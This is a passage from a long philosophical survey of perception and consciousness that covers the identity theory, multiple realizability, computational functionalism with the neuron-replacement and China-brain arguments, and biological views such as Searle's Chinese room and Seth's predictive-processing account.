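2. Physical events have only physical explanations.
3. The typical effects of experiences include physical events, such as speech and movement.
4. So whatever has the causes and effects of an experience is physical, and in practice neural states are the only candidates.
5. So experiences are neural states.

David Lewis's model for this identity was a bicycle combination lock. By definition, the lock is unlocked when it is in whatever state typically results from setting the combination and typically lets the lock open at a gentle pull. Setting the combination lines up the slots in a row of discs inside the lock, which lets it open. So for these locks, being unlocked is having the slots in line, not a further state that accompanies the alignment.

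Behaviourists, who defined mental states as dispositions to behave, could not account for a perfect actor who pretends to be in pain for life, or for a completely paralysed person who feels pain but can never show it. Lewis's definition allows for both, because it mentions only *typical* causes and effects and includes other experiences among them. He also rejected the dualist argument that a non-physical experience causes behaviour because it always accompanies the physical cause. A "power on" light may always accompany the current in a motor, but it does not make the motor run.

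The easiest premise to reject is that causes and effects define experiences, which Lewis did not claim to prove. Once we know how a lock's discs work, nothing remains to explain about its being unlocked, but many people think something remains to explain about seeing red even after we know what causes it and what it makes people do. Papineau himself rejects Lewis's definition. He thinks we pick out pain directly, by how it feels, and not as whatever state plays a certain role.

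The premise about physics has a gap too. *Problems with Lewis' argument for the identity theory* (2012) objects that Lewis argues for a weak version of this premise but relies on a stronger one. He argues that we never *need* non-physical things to explain physical events, then assumes that non-physical things have no physical effects. But they might be additional causes of events that already have physical causes. An identity theorist needs a further premise to rule this out.

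### The argument from the completeness of physics

Papineau's version of the argument supplies that premise, and it doesn't define experiences by their roles:

1. Conscious percepts have physical effects. Seeing the red light makes the driver brake.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
3. The physical effects of percepts do not always have two separate sufficient causes.
4. So percepts are not separate from the physical causes of those effects.

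The *completeness of physics*, also called the causal closure of the physical, is the claim that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. Montero and Papineau (2005), in *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, word it to allow for chance: preceding physical conditions and laws determine every physical event, in so far as anything determines it. If quantum events are random, physics still fixes their probabilities, and a separate mind could make a difference only by altering them. The third premise denies that every voluntary movement has two independent causes, each sufficient on its own. An event can occasionally have two such causes, as when a firing squad's victim is hit by two bullets that would each have been fatal, but it would be astonishing if this were true of every voluntary movement in history.

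Completeness is a claim about the world and could be false. Papineau gives its history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007). Early in the seventeenth century, physicists thought that matter could move matter only by striking it. Leibniz saw that this meant an immaterial mind could not move the body. Newton's physics allowed forces that act without contact and set no limit on how many kinds there were, so early Newtonians added mental and vital forces to gravity and magnetism.

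In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists accepted that energy is conserved. According to *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*, philosophers often try to derive completeness from conservation laws, but energy conservation alone is not enough. It rules out mental forces that appear from nowhere and add energy, but still allows a mental force that stores energy and releases it by strict laws. Many people in the late nineteenth century believed in such a store, which they called "nervous energy".

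On Papineau's account, twentieth-century physiology settled the question of whether special mental forces exist. Researchers learned in detail how nerve cells work and found no effects that required forces absent from non-living matter. By the 1950s few scientists believed in special mental forces, and philosophers began to publish arguments for physicalism in the same decade. Papineau takes this timing as a sign that the philosophers relied on the completeness of physics even when they did not state it.

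The physiological evidence against special mental causes is that no investigation has found any. Montero and Papineau describe the inference as an ordinary, fallible induction. If such causes existed, some investigation should have found them by now. They consider the objection that someone who visits a cellar only by day has no good evidence that it contains no bats. The strength of the evidence depends on the kind of mental cause. A force at work in every nerve cell would almost certainly have shown up when physiologists isolated single cells and measured the currents, but one that acted only in a whole, waking brain, and on a few neurons at a time, could have escaped notice. Nobody has positive evidence for either kind of force.

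Dualists can accept completeness if they deny that percepts have physical effects. This view, *epiphenomenalism*, is hard to accept because it implies that the driver's seeing red would play no part in the braking, or in the driver's later remark that the light looked red. Papineau points out that epiphenomenalists' own experiences would have no influence on their belief that experiences exist.

This argument has the best support of the three, but it does not establish the identity theory. It shows that a percept is not separate from its neural basis, N, which would also be true if N *realised* the percept without being identical to it. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected that if a realised percept is a different property from N, the problem of two causes returns. Defenders of realisation reply that the two causes are not independent, since N is all that the percept requires.

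Those who think a percept is realised by a brain process, rather than identical to it, can add the example of a pigeon that pecks at crimson tiles. If it would peck at any shade of red, it pecks because the tiles are red, not because they are crimson. Similarly, if many other neural patterns would also have made the driver brake, perhaps the driver brakes because of seeing red, not because of the exact pattern N. Whether a percept is identical to N or realised by it therefore depends on whether very different processes could be the same percept.

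### The octopus in pain

Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that creatures with very different brains could share a mental state such as pain. If pain is one kind of physical and chemical state of the brain, as the identity theory holds, every creature that feels pain must be able to be in that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes his appeal to the wide variety of animals that seem to feel pain. One is the octopus, whose last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple nervous system. Putnam thought it very unlikely that human and octopus brains share a state that occurs in all and only the creatures in pain. If humans and octopuses share even one mental state that has a different physical basis in each, the identity theory is false. Putnam took mental states to be functional states that different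 brains can share, and this view became the main rival to the identity theory.

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, replied that Putnam's "physical-chemical state" is not a notion neuroscientists use. Neuroscientists compare activity in brain areas, which they map partly by function and partly by comparing species. Korbinian Brodmann based his early twentieth-century maps of the cortex on 55 species and gave corresponding areas the same number in each. Much of what researchers know about human vision comes from macaque monkeys, in which one study distinguished 32 visual areas. Brain-imaging studies average over many people, which would blur the results badly if each person's brain did the same job in a different place.

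In *Multiple realizability revisited* (1999), a journal article, Bechtel and Mundale also argued that Putnam compared minds by a coarse standard and brains by a fine one. By a coarse standard, octopuses and humans both feel hunger, and perhaps their brains are also alike. By a fine standard, their brains differ, but so does their hunger, since they want different foods and look for them in different ways.

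The evidence from brain maps is weaker than it looks because Brodmann's species were all mammals, which inherited their cortex from a common ancestor, so similarities among them are to be expected. *Testing Multiple Readability* objects that the relevant evidence comes from traits that evolved separately. The octopus is therefore a much better test than the macaque. This objection doesn't undermine the point about grain, but that point has its own problem. If a hungry octopus's brain and a hungry person's brain are alike only in that their activity makes the animal look for food, they share only a role, and the identity theory has become functionalism.

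The most careful treatment is by Polger and Shapiro (2016), in *The Multiple Realization Book*, who ask exactly what kind of difference would count against the identity theory. Two things realise the same kind in different ways, on their account, only if they meet four conditions:

- One system of classification puts them in the same kind.
- Another puts them in different kinds.
- The features that separate them in the second system are among those that make them alike in the first.
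- The difference between them is more than the ordinary variation within a kind.

Two corkscrews with handles of different colours realise "corkscrew" in the same way, because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. Two corkscrews whose handles differ slightly in length also realise it in the same way. Length matters, but small differences in it are ordinary variation. Polger and Shapiro say that the small differences in the light-sensitive proteins of human cones, found among people with normal colour vision, are ordinary variation too.

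They find that most of the standard examples fail these conditions. They also find too little support in three more general considerations: separate species evolving similar abilities, artificial intelligence, and the brain's capacity to reuse its parts. Levin (2016), in a review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, mentions that some philosophers treat this capacity as evidence that one mental state can have different neural bases in the same person at different times.

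Putnam's side can still claim that pain without N is possible, whether or not it ever occurs. Polger and Shapiro, in *Evidence and Modality*, answer that showing such a case is possible should be harder if nobody has found an actual one. They wrote in the book that "stories about Commander Data are not data", referring to the android in *Star Trek*. This is a fair demand, but it doesn't settle the question of the octopus, since nobody knows enough about octopus pain to say whether it meets the four conditions.

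An identity theorist can also limit the claim to a species, as Lewis limited his claim about alignment to "these locks". Pain in human beings would then be N, and pain in octopuses something else. But "pain" would no longer name one kind of brain process, so the theorist could explain what a person in pain and an octopus in pain have in common only by mentioning the role.

### Could the identity have failed to hold?

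Place, Smart and Lewis all thought that experiences are brain processes as a matter of fact and not of necessity. In lectures of 1970, later published as *Naming and Necessity*, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that true identities of this sort cannot be accidental:

1. If two names each pick out the same thing in every possible situation, and they name one thing, that thing could not have been two.
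2. "Pain" and "N" are names of this kind.
3. It seems possible for pain to occur without N, and for N to occur without pain.
4. Nothing explains this appearance away.
5. So pain and N really can come apart, and they are not identical.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that nothing explains away the appearance that pain might have been something other than a brain process. Heat is the motion of molecules, and it also seems that heat might have been something else. Kripke explained this by separating heat from the sensation of heat. We are really imagining a world where something other than molecular motion causes that sensation, and such a world is possible. The same explanation does not work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain.

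Smart had considered the objection that someone could imagine being turned to stone and still having aches. He replied that he could equally imagine that lightning was not an electrical discharge. Kripke's argument shows that this reply is not enough, because Smart could be imagining something else that looks like lightning, whereas anything that feels like an ache is an ache.

Lewis can reject the premise about names because he thinks "pain" works like "the colour of my socks", which picks out blue but might have picked out grey. N is pain because of the role it happens to play, so the identity could have failed. The state that is now someone's agony might therefore have existed without hurting if its causes and effects had been different, a consequence Kripke found absurd.

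Other physicalists accept that the identity is necessary if it is true, and try to explain why it seems accidental. Papineau begins with the idea that we can think of one state, pain, either directly, often while having or imagining it, or as the firing of certain neurons. Thinking of something directly does not reveal everything about it, so a person might know exactly how pain feels without knowing that it is a neural process. Similarly, Cary Grant was Archie Leach and could not have been anyone else, but someone who knows both names may still have to discover that they refer to the same man.

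Papineau also thinks that nearly everyone, physicalists included, finds the identity almost impossible to believe even after accepting the arguments for it. We are puzzled by the suggestion that Marilyn Monroe might have existed without Norma Jean Baker, because we know they were one woman, but we readily imagine a brain like ours with no feelings. Papineau concludes that we still think of brain and feeling as two things. He finds the same habit in scientific prose that says brain processes "give rise to" experiences. That phrase suits fire and smoke, which are different things, but not sodium chloride and salt, which are the same thing.

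If this is right, people would feel that pain and N could occur without each other whether or not the two were identical, so the feeling is poor evidence that they can. Kripke's defenders can reply that experience is a special case, because anyone who feels pain knows what pain essentially is. Papineau thinks that introspection, like any other source of information, is fallible and reveals only part of the truth. The dispute therefore depends on whether having an experience reveals its whole nature, as do the arguments that a physical description leaves experience out.

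### Who holds the view now

By the 1970s most physicalists had moved to functionalism. Endicott, writing about *The Multiple Realization Book*, calls Polger and Shapiro the leading voices of a "counter-revolution". Polger had already reassessed Smart's paper on its fiftieth anniversary, in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?* Polger and Shapiro defend what they call a modest identity theory, which allows psychologists several legitimate ways of sorting mental states into kinds and does not require psychology to give way to neuroscience. Papineau defends a form of physicalism that covers both identity and realisation, and bases it on completeness.

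None of them has explained what distinguishes the brain processes that are experiences from those that are not. Smart left this question open, but he guessed that the difference might lie in the brain's active attempt to match incoming signals, an idea he took from the information theorist Donald MacKay.

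## The computational view: a perception is a computation the brain carries out

Computational functionalists answer the question Smart left open by saying that a brain process is a percept because of the computation it carries out. McCulloch and Pitts had already made the claim that neurons compute precise in 1943, more than a decade before Place's paper, and they illustrated it with an illusion.

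### A network that feels a cold touch as hot

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, described the nervous system as a net of units that are either on or off. Warren McCulloch was a neurophysiologist and Walter Pitts a young logician. Time in their net moves in equal steps, each as long as the delay at a synapse, and a neuron either fires or stays silent at each step. Some synapses are excitatory, which means that they push the next neuron towards firing, and others are inhibitory and prevent it. A neuron with threshold *θ* fires at step *t* if and only if

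active excitatory synapses at *t* − 1 ≥ *θ*, and active inhibitory synapses at *t* − 1 = 0.

The wiring and the thresholds never change.

If something cold touches the skin for a moment, a person feels heat. If it stays longer, the person feels only cold. McCulloch and Pitts assumed one receptor for heat, H, and one for cold, C, and two further neurons, "hot" and "cold", whose firing implies the corresponding sensation. They required that

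hot(*t*) = H(*t* − 1) or [C(*t* − 3) and not C(*t* − 2)]

cold(*t*) = C(*t* − 2) and C(*t* − 1).

Two extra neurons, A and B, are enough to build this. A fires one step after C does. The cold neuron fires only if A and C both fired at the previous step. A excites B and C inhibits it, so B fires only when a cold signal has just stopped. The hot neuron fires if either H or B fired at the previous step. The table shows which neurons fire when the cold object stays on the skin for one step and for three.

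| Step | One-step touch | Three-step touch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C |
| 2 | A | C, A |
| 3 | B | C, A, cold |
| 4 | hot | A, cold |
| 5 | none | B |
| 6 | none | hot |

The brief touch makes the hot neuron fire although nothing hot has touched the skin. The longer touch produces cold with no warmth beforehand, as McCulloch and Pitts wanted. But their equations also produce a flash of heat after the longer touch ends, which they do not mention and which doesn't match the sensation they described. Adding the condition that C was silent at *t* − 4 fixes this, and one of their theorems guarantees that some net satisfies the amended rule, though perhaps with a longer delay.

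The neuron that signals heat fires the same way whether a warm object or a brief touch of a cold one set it off. McCulloch and Pitts concluded that activity in a net never fully determines the stimulus that caused it, and that what people perceive depends on how their neurons are connected.

### What the theorems established

McCulloch and Pitts proved that anyone who knows the wiring of a net without loops can write a logical expression for when each neuron fires. The expression combines statements such as "C fired three steps ago" using "and", "or" and "and not". They also proved that every such expression describes the behavior of some net without loops. These expressions exclude rules that would make a neuron fire after all the others had been silent. Many differently wired nets satisfy any one expression.

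Nets with loops are harder to analyse because activity can circulate in them indefinitely, so a neuron's firing may depend on whether something happened at any time in the past. McCulloch and Pitts also stated, without proof, that a net equipped with a tape and the means to read and move it can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer, which follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. McCulloch and Pitts took this match as support for Turing's definition of what is computable.

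The net contains several idealisations, which are assumptions that the modeller knows are false. Real synapses change with learning, for example, and real neurons become harder to excite after frequent firing. McCulloch and Pitts showed that a fixed net with extra neurons and loops can reproduce the results of both effects, though perhaps not at the same speed. They warned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They thought the real causes were continuous electrical and chemical changes.

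The theorems show that nets of idealised neurons can compute and can produce a great deal of behaviour. They leave open whether other features of neurons matter to perception. They also do not explain why the firing of the hot neuron should feel like anything, since McCulloch and Pitts assumed that it goes with a sensation of heat.

### Putnam's machine tables

If many nets satisfy one expression, perhaps a sensation goes with the expression and not with any particular net. Putnam developed a version of this idea using machine tables. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, illustrates such tables with a vending machine that sells Coke for ten cents:

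| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nickel (5 cents)** | Give nothing, go to state 2 | Give a Coke, go to state 1 |
| **Dime (10 cents)** | Give a Coke, stay in state 1 | Give a Coke and a nickel, go to state 1 |

The table specifies the coins and the drinks, but it specifies the two states only by how they lead to each other and to the machine's outputs. State 2 is whatever condition the machine is in when it has already received five cents. It could be the position of a lever or a charge on a chip.

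Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, a paper that first appeared in 1967, proposed that being in pain is a state of this abstract kind. An organism's table would be vastly larger than a vending machine's, and would give the probability of each next state instead of fixing it. His hypothesis has three substantive parts:

- Every organism that can feel pain fits a machine table of a certain kind.
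- No such organism divides into parts that each fit a table of that kind.
- The organism is in pain exactly when it receives inputs from a particular set.

The right kind of machine table would include something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to the body. The organism would strongly prefer to avoid the inputs that count as painful. Putnam's first condition was also that the organism fits some machine table, but he conceded that this condition was empty because everything fits one under some description. He later turned this kind of observation into a theorem against functionalism.

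People have thought that the material should not matter mainly because a machine table, like the traffic signal's rule, does not specify materials, so neurons, relays and chips can all satisfy it. If a mental state is a position in a table, it is *multiply realisable*, meaning that it can occur in physically different systems. Putnam also argued that we judge an octopus to be hungry from its behaviour, and that similar behaviour is better evidence of similar organisation than of similar chemistry. This argument is persuasive for hunger and thirst, which people recognise largely by what an animal does. It is weaker for what red looks like, because two people could sort colours identically without their behaviour showing whether they see them the same way.

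Functionalism does not imply physicalism. Putnam pointed out that a body with an immaterial soul could also fit a machine table.

Block and Jerry Fodor soon argued against his version in *What Psychological States Are Not* (1972), and Brown, in *Functionalism and Sensations*, calls the result a definite refutation. One problem is that a machine is in only one state of its table at a time, whereas a driver can see a red light, hear a horn and worry about being late all at once. Functionalists responded by describing a mind as a network of many states, each defined by its causal role, as in Lewis's argument.

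In a toy example, Block defines pain as the state that is caused by skin damage and causes both worry and an "ouch", where worry causes a wrinkled brow. He notes that a machine with artificial skin, a brow and a recorded "ouch" would be easy to build and would satisfy this definition without feeling anything. A functionalist therefore needs a much richer psychological theory, and has to bet that nothing could satisfy it without being in pain. Computational functionalists add that the roles in the theory are steps in a computation, which other functionalists need not accept. Functionalism in its various forms was the most popular view of consciousness in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, with 33% accepting or leaning towards it, against 22% for dualism and 13% for the identity theory.

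### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses (including how it represents its inputs and outputs), and how a physical material carries out that procedure. His best-known example was a model of how the visual system finds edges.

In the cold-touch net, the task is to tell a brief cold contact from a lasting one. The procedure is to store the previous signal for one step and compare it with the current one, and the material is a handful of neurons. A different procedure, such as counting the steps for which C stays active, would do the same task, and electrical relays could carry out either procedure.

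Marr's levels are a scheme for explaining vision, not a theory of what makes it conscious. Computational functionalists adopt the scheme and add that a percept depends only on the task and the procedure. Marr did not think the levels were completely independent. In a passage that Rosa Cao quotes in a 2022 paper, he wrote that "some styles of algorithm will suit some physical substrates better than others". A brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while a conventional computer has roughly as many connections as switching elements. A procedure that is fast in one may therefore be very slow in the other.

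Functionalists also disagree about whether having a mind depends on how a brain computes or only on what it computes. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, describes a body whose brain is a computer with an enormous set of spreadsheets. At each moment the computer looks up the pattern of signals from the senses, sends the listed response to the muscles, and opens the sheet named in the next column. The body behaves just as its owner would have. Most functionalists deny, or at least doubt, that such a system has a mind. Pelczar argues that the internal workings make no difference so long as a brain's outputs depend on its inputs in the right way.

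Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, extend Marr's scheme to five levels: a system's behaviour, its computations, its internal causal structure, the organism as a whole, and the organism together with its environment. They suggest that theories of consciousness differ largely over which level is critical. The choice matters a great deal. When they applied their framework to current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8 under different assumptions. They warn that this spread shows how much the assumptions matter and is not an established range.

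### Replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known argument that the material makes no difference is due to Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers defines a system's *functional organisation* by its number of parts, the possible states of each part, and the way each part's state depends on earlier states and on inputs. He argues that any two systems with the same organisation, at a fine enough grain, have the same experiences:

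1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a silicon copy of a person's organisation has no experience at all.
2. Replace one of the person's neurons with a chip. Sensors pick up the electrical and chemical signals that the neuron would have received, the chip works out the response, and other devices produce the neuron's usual outputs.
3. Replace a neighbouring neuron and connect the two chips directly, leaving out the chemistry between them. Carry on until only chips remain.
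4. Each replacement does what the original did, so the person's behaviour stays the same throughout.
5. If the silicon copy has no experience, the person's experience either vanishes suddenly at some step or fades gradually.
6. If it vanishes suddenly, then swapping one neuron, or even a few molecules, switches a whole field of experience on and off. No known law of nature works like that.
7. If it fades, then someone halfway through, whom Chalmers calls Joe, watches a basketball game and sees only a tepid pink, yet says and judges that the players' uniforms are bright red. Joe is thinking as clearly as ever and is wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
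8. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the silicon copy probably has experience after all.

This leaves open whether the copy's experience is of the same kind as the person's. Suppose the copy sees blue where the person sees red, and the person's neurons are replaced with chips in ten equal steps. Red and blue are so different that the experience must change noticeably in at least one step. Suppose the chips for that step are installed in the person's head next to the neurons they would replace, with a switch between them. Each time someone flips the switch, the person's experience of an apple jumps between two colours. But the rest of the brain works exactly as before, so the person never notices. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than the case of Joe.

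He does not call this a proof. His conclusion covers only which experiences accompany which kinds of organisation under the actual laws of nature. A dualist could accept it, and so could someone who thinks the brain's organisation is too complicated for any computer to reproduce. Computational functionalism adds that the relevant organisation is a computation and that nothing else is needed for experience.

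The philosopher John Searle objects that Joe might know his sight was failing and want to say so, but hear his own voice reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that Joe's remaining neurons are doing what they always did, so they could not produce new thoughts of alarm. Some blind patients sincerely deny that they are blind, but Chalmers argues that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not.

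The more serious difficulty is how much we can expect people to notice about their own experience. *What Is a Mind?* describes a gadget that replaces the visual cortex and sends the same signals as before to the areas that control speech and movement. It argues that because the rest of the person's mental activity would not change, it is absurd to suppose that the experience would. By contrast, Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, sees nothing absurd in a real change of experience that introspection misses, if the signals reaching the front of the brain are exactly the same.

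Schwitzgebel's objection is strong. The chips guarantee that Joe gives the same reports whether or not his experience changes, so his reports cannot be evidence that it stays the same. Chalmers admits that the experiment would have little point, because we know in advance what the subject would say. His argument therefore rests on the principle that a clear-headed person cannot be wildly wrong about what they are experiencing. That principle is plausible for people with ordinary brains, the only cases anyone has observed. To extend it to a brain that is half silicon, Chalmers has to assume that silicon makes no difference to how accurately a person judges their own experience, and a sceptic about silicon has no reason to grant that.

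### What a chip would have to copy

The argument also requires a chip that can do everything relevant that a neuron does. In the simplest picture, that means receiving and sending spikes, but Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that this picture is out of date.

Nitric oxide, a gas that some neurons produce, spreads through membranes and affects nearby cells without needing a synapse. Astrocytes, star-shaped brain cells that do not fire spikes as neurons do, help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control startle responses. ATP, the molecule that powers cells, also acts as a signal between them, so a neuron's metabolism does more than supply it with energy. Single dendrites can produce local spikes that release neurotransmitter and rarely affect the rest of the cell. Active neurons also create electric fields that slightly alter the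 voltage of their neighbours.

A chip that copied only the spikes would therefore not preserve the person's organisation. Its neighbours, for example, would stop receiving nitric oxide, and their synapses would begin to change differently. The fourth step of the replacement argument would certainly fail in time, though perhaps not in the first second.

Chalmers can reply that the chip was too crude. If other brain cells matter, he says, the engineers should replace them too, and a chip could carry a small supply of nitric oxide. Once chips have replaced a whole region, they could calculate how the gas would have spread and send one another the results. This restores the argument, because the improved chips again leave behaviour unchanged.

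It is unclear whether anyone could build the better copy. Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a huge amount of computing. Chalmers regards a lack of room for the chips as a technical obstacle that doesn't affect the principle. But a copy that has to control a living body must keep up with it, and if every available material is far too slow or too bulky, the laws of nature make the copy impossible.

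Even that would not refute Chalmers's principle that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if only neurons, glia (the brain's other main cells, including astrocytes) and similar materials can have the organisation. Cao disputes the assumption that very different materials could have it, and says explicitly that she is not disputing the principle itself. She is more hopeful about narrow abilities studied under restricted conditions, where artificial networks have sometimes matched biological responses strikingly well.

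The computational functionalist must describe the brain at a level of detail that is neither too coarse nor too fine. If the description includes only spikes, a copy built from it may not behave like the original. If it includes every molecule, the copy is another brain, and physicalists already agree that a physical duplicate would have the same experiences. Chalmers has one good reason to think that experience doesn't depend on the finest details. The molecules in a neuron change from moment to moment, and if experience depended on each of them, colours might be shifting all the time without our noticing. Experience therefore probably survives the ordinary turnover of molecules in living cells, but this is not evidence about silicon, which differs from a neuron in many other ways.

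Anil Seth, a neuroscientist and one of Chandaria's co-authors, has also challenged computational functionalism and explored biological alternatives. Pelczar distinguishes two kinds of biological objection. Cao thinks biology matters because only biological materials can perform the relevant functions. Block thinks biology contributes something to consciousness beyond any function, so his objection, unlike Cao's, would still apply to a perfect silicon copy.

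### A nation in place of a brain

Block's most famous argument concerns a functional copy of a human being run by people instead of chips. He first imagines a robot body with a crowd of little men in its head, each responsible for one square of the machine table that describes some human being. For example, one man's whole job is to press output button 191 and change the state to M when the posted state is G and input 17 arrives. *The China Brain*, an excerpt from the same paper (Block 1978), then gives the jobs to the billion people of China, who communicate with the robot body by radio and see the current state displayed on satellites. For an hour, the nation and the body together satisfy the same table as the human being. Later retellings usually have each person play the part of a neuron.

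According to machine functionalism, if a human being is in pain, so is a nation designed to mimic that person. Block thinks there is serious doubt that there is anything it is like to be the nation, beyond what it is like to be each citizen. To the objection that a brain seems no more likely to have experiences than a crowd, Block replies that we know brains can have them because we have both brains and experiences. He adds that because the nation is designed to mimic a person, its design explains its screams better than pain does.

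One functionalist reply is that Putnam's account already excluded the nation, because it denies pain to anything whose parts can feel pain on their own, as people can. He included this condition to rule out swarms of bees. But it has the strange consequence that if every human neuron turned out to contain a tiny creature capable of pain, no human being would ever have been in pain.

*A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan 1987) reports that Paul and Patricia Churchland objected to the numbers. They calculated that an adequate table would need at least 10^30,000,000 little men, because a system of only 100 million on-off parts has about that many possible states and the table needs squares for each of them. Nobody has reliable intuitions about a crowd that size, which would vastly outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reply to Block's original story but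 not to the retelling, which has one task per neuron. If the brain has 86 billion neurons, the usual estimate, each of a billion people would manage 86 of them. They could not do it quickly enough to control a body in real time, though it is hard to see why speed alone should decide whether the system feels anything.

Chalmers accepts that the nation would be conscious. He thinks intuition is a poor guide here, and that tiny people could replace neurons one by one, just as chips could, so anyone who accepts the argument about silicon should accept it about the nation. If so, the nation's experience is no stranger than the brain's. This argument has the same weak point as the one about silicon, because both rely on the half-replaced person being right about their own experience.

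Cao's work suggests a reply that concedes much more. She argues that some imaginary minds, including a lookup-table mind and a conscious ant colony, only seem to have the right functional organisation because their inventors described it too simply. The same is true of the nation if the relevant organisation includes diffusing gases, metabolism and precise timing. A functionalist can then deny that the nation sees red, but only by adopting a standard that silicon may not meet either. Block had predicted a similar problem, arguing that any functionalism strict enough to exclude systems without minds would also exclude systems with minds.

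## The biological view: a perception depends on the living tissue itself

Two years after Block imagined a nation running a copy of a human mind, Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, gave the whole job to one man. He imagines sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rulebook in English for matching Chinese symbols to one another by shape. People outside pass in more symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which ones to pass back. Unknown to him, one batch is a story, another consists of questions about it, and the symbols he returns are answers. With practice and good rules, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle's argument is:

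1. A computer running a program only turns symbols into other symbols, by rules that depend on their shape.
2. A person could do the same with any program and not understand Chinese.
3. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

The argument concerns understanding, and more generally *intentionality*, the feature of mental states that makes them about something. Seeing has this feature too, since the driver's perception is of a traffic light. If no program is enough for understanding a story, it seems that no program is enough for seeing a red light either.

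### The room and the robot

Some critics replied that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be a part of him, and he would still not understand Chinese. But this answer assumes that people understand whatever any part of them understands, which a functionalist can deny. Searle also pointed out that his stomach runs programs, under some description, but nobody thinks it understands anything. A functionalist can reply that the stomach runs the wrong programs, but then has to say what makes a program the right kind.

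In another reply, which bears more directly on perception, the computer sits inside a robot with a television camera and limbs, so that its symbols depend on what is in front of it. Searle answered that anyone who makes this reply concedes that thinking is more than manipulating symbols, because it adds causal connections to the world. He also thought the addition made no difference. If he sat inside the robot in place of the computer, some of the symbols he received would come from the camera and some he sent out would move the legs, but he would not know either fact, and he would not see what the camera was pointing at.

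That is true of the man, but it proves little about the robot. No single neuron in the driver's visual cortex sees red either, yet the driver does. We would not expect someone who does the work of one component to have the experiences of the whole. Searle's answer works only if his earlier answer about memorising the system does.

A third group of critics proposed a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. In reply, Searle imagined replacing the neurons with water pipes and the synapses with valves, which a man opens and closes according to a rulebook. He thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He argued that the program copies the pattern of firing but leaves out what the firing does, which he called the brain's causal powers.

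Searle held that mental states are biological products, as likely to depend on particular chemistry as photosynthesis or the production of milk. He thought it was an empirical question whether Martians could have minds with brains made of different stuff, like whether a chemical other than chlorophyll could support photosynthesis. But while biologists can explain what chlorophyll does to make sugar, he never identified the causal powers that let neurons produce experience. His successors have mostly tried to identify those powers.

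### Simulating a storm and making one

Searle also compared minds to the weather. A computer simulation of a rainstorm does not make anyone wet, and he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. *Simulating* a process means reproducing its description in another medium, while *instantiating* it means being a case of it. A weather program stores numbers for the pressure, temperature and moisture at many points and updates them using equations. When it predicts rain, some of those numbers change, but no water falls. Similarly, a program that simulated the driver's visual cortex would store numbers for voltages, but no charged atoms would cross a cell membrane.

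Some simulations do instantiate what they simulate, however. A program that simulates a pocket calculator and returns 42 for 17 plus 25 has really added the numbers, because adding is getting from inputs to the right output by a suitable rule. Seth accepts this in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), but holds that simulating a thing guarantees instantiating it only if computation is sufficient for that thing, as it is for arithmetic but not for storms or digestion.

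The storm comparison therefore can't show that perception isn't a computation, because the comparison holds only if perception isn't a computation. It does show that being able to simulate a brain on a computer is no reason, on its own, to think the simulation would see anything. Block made the same point to the physicist Sean Carroll in 2026. A machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning arguably reasons, but one that carries out the computations involved in freezing need not freeze anything. Block thinks nobody knows whether consciousness is like reasoning or like freezing in this respect.

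Carroll suggested that a simulated person in the simulated storm would report getting wet. Seth replied that this assumes a simulated person can have experiences, which is the point in dispute.

The line between simulating a process and instantiating it is also uncertain. A scale model of a river both simulates the river and instantiates flowing water, and Seth allows that the more of a mechanism's physical detail a simulation reproduces, the closer it comes to being that mechanism. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, draw a sharp line, holding that a system instantiates consciousness only if it *is* the relevant physical process and that anything less is simulation. But two storms never match molecule for molecule, so we need to know which features make both of them storms. Proponents of the biological view likewise have to identify which features make a physical process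 an experience.

### Regulating a living body

Seth's answer begins with *predictive processing*, a family of theories in which the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals. It compares the signals it predicted with those that arrive and revises the guess to reduce the difference, called the prediction error. On this account, what the driver sees is the content of the brain's current best guess.

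The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, such as those from the heart. Seth thinks these predictions serve mainly as targets for regulating the body. For example, blood pressure rises briefly when someone stands up, which prevents fainting. In his view, vision presents objects in space because visual predictions are about what is there, while emotions feel good or bad because bodily predictions serve to keep the body alive. This is a reason to think that regulating a body shapes human experience, but it doesn't show that a machine regulating something else would have no experience.

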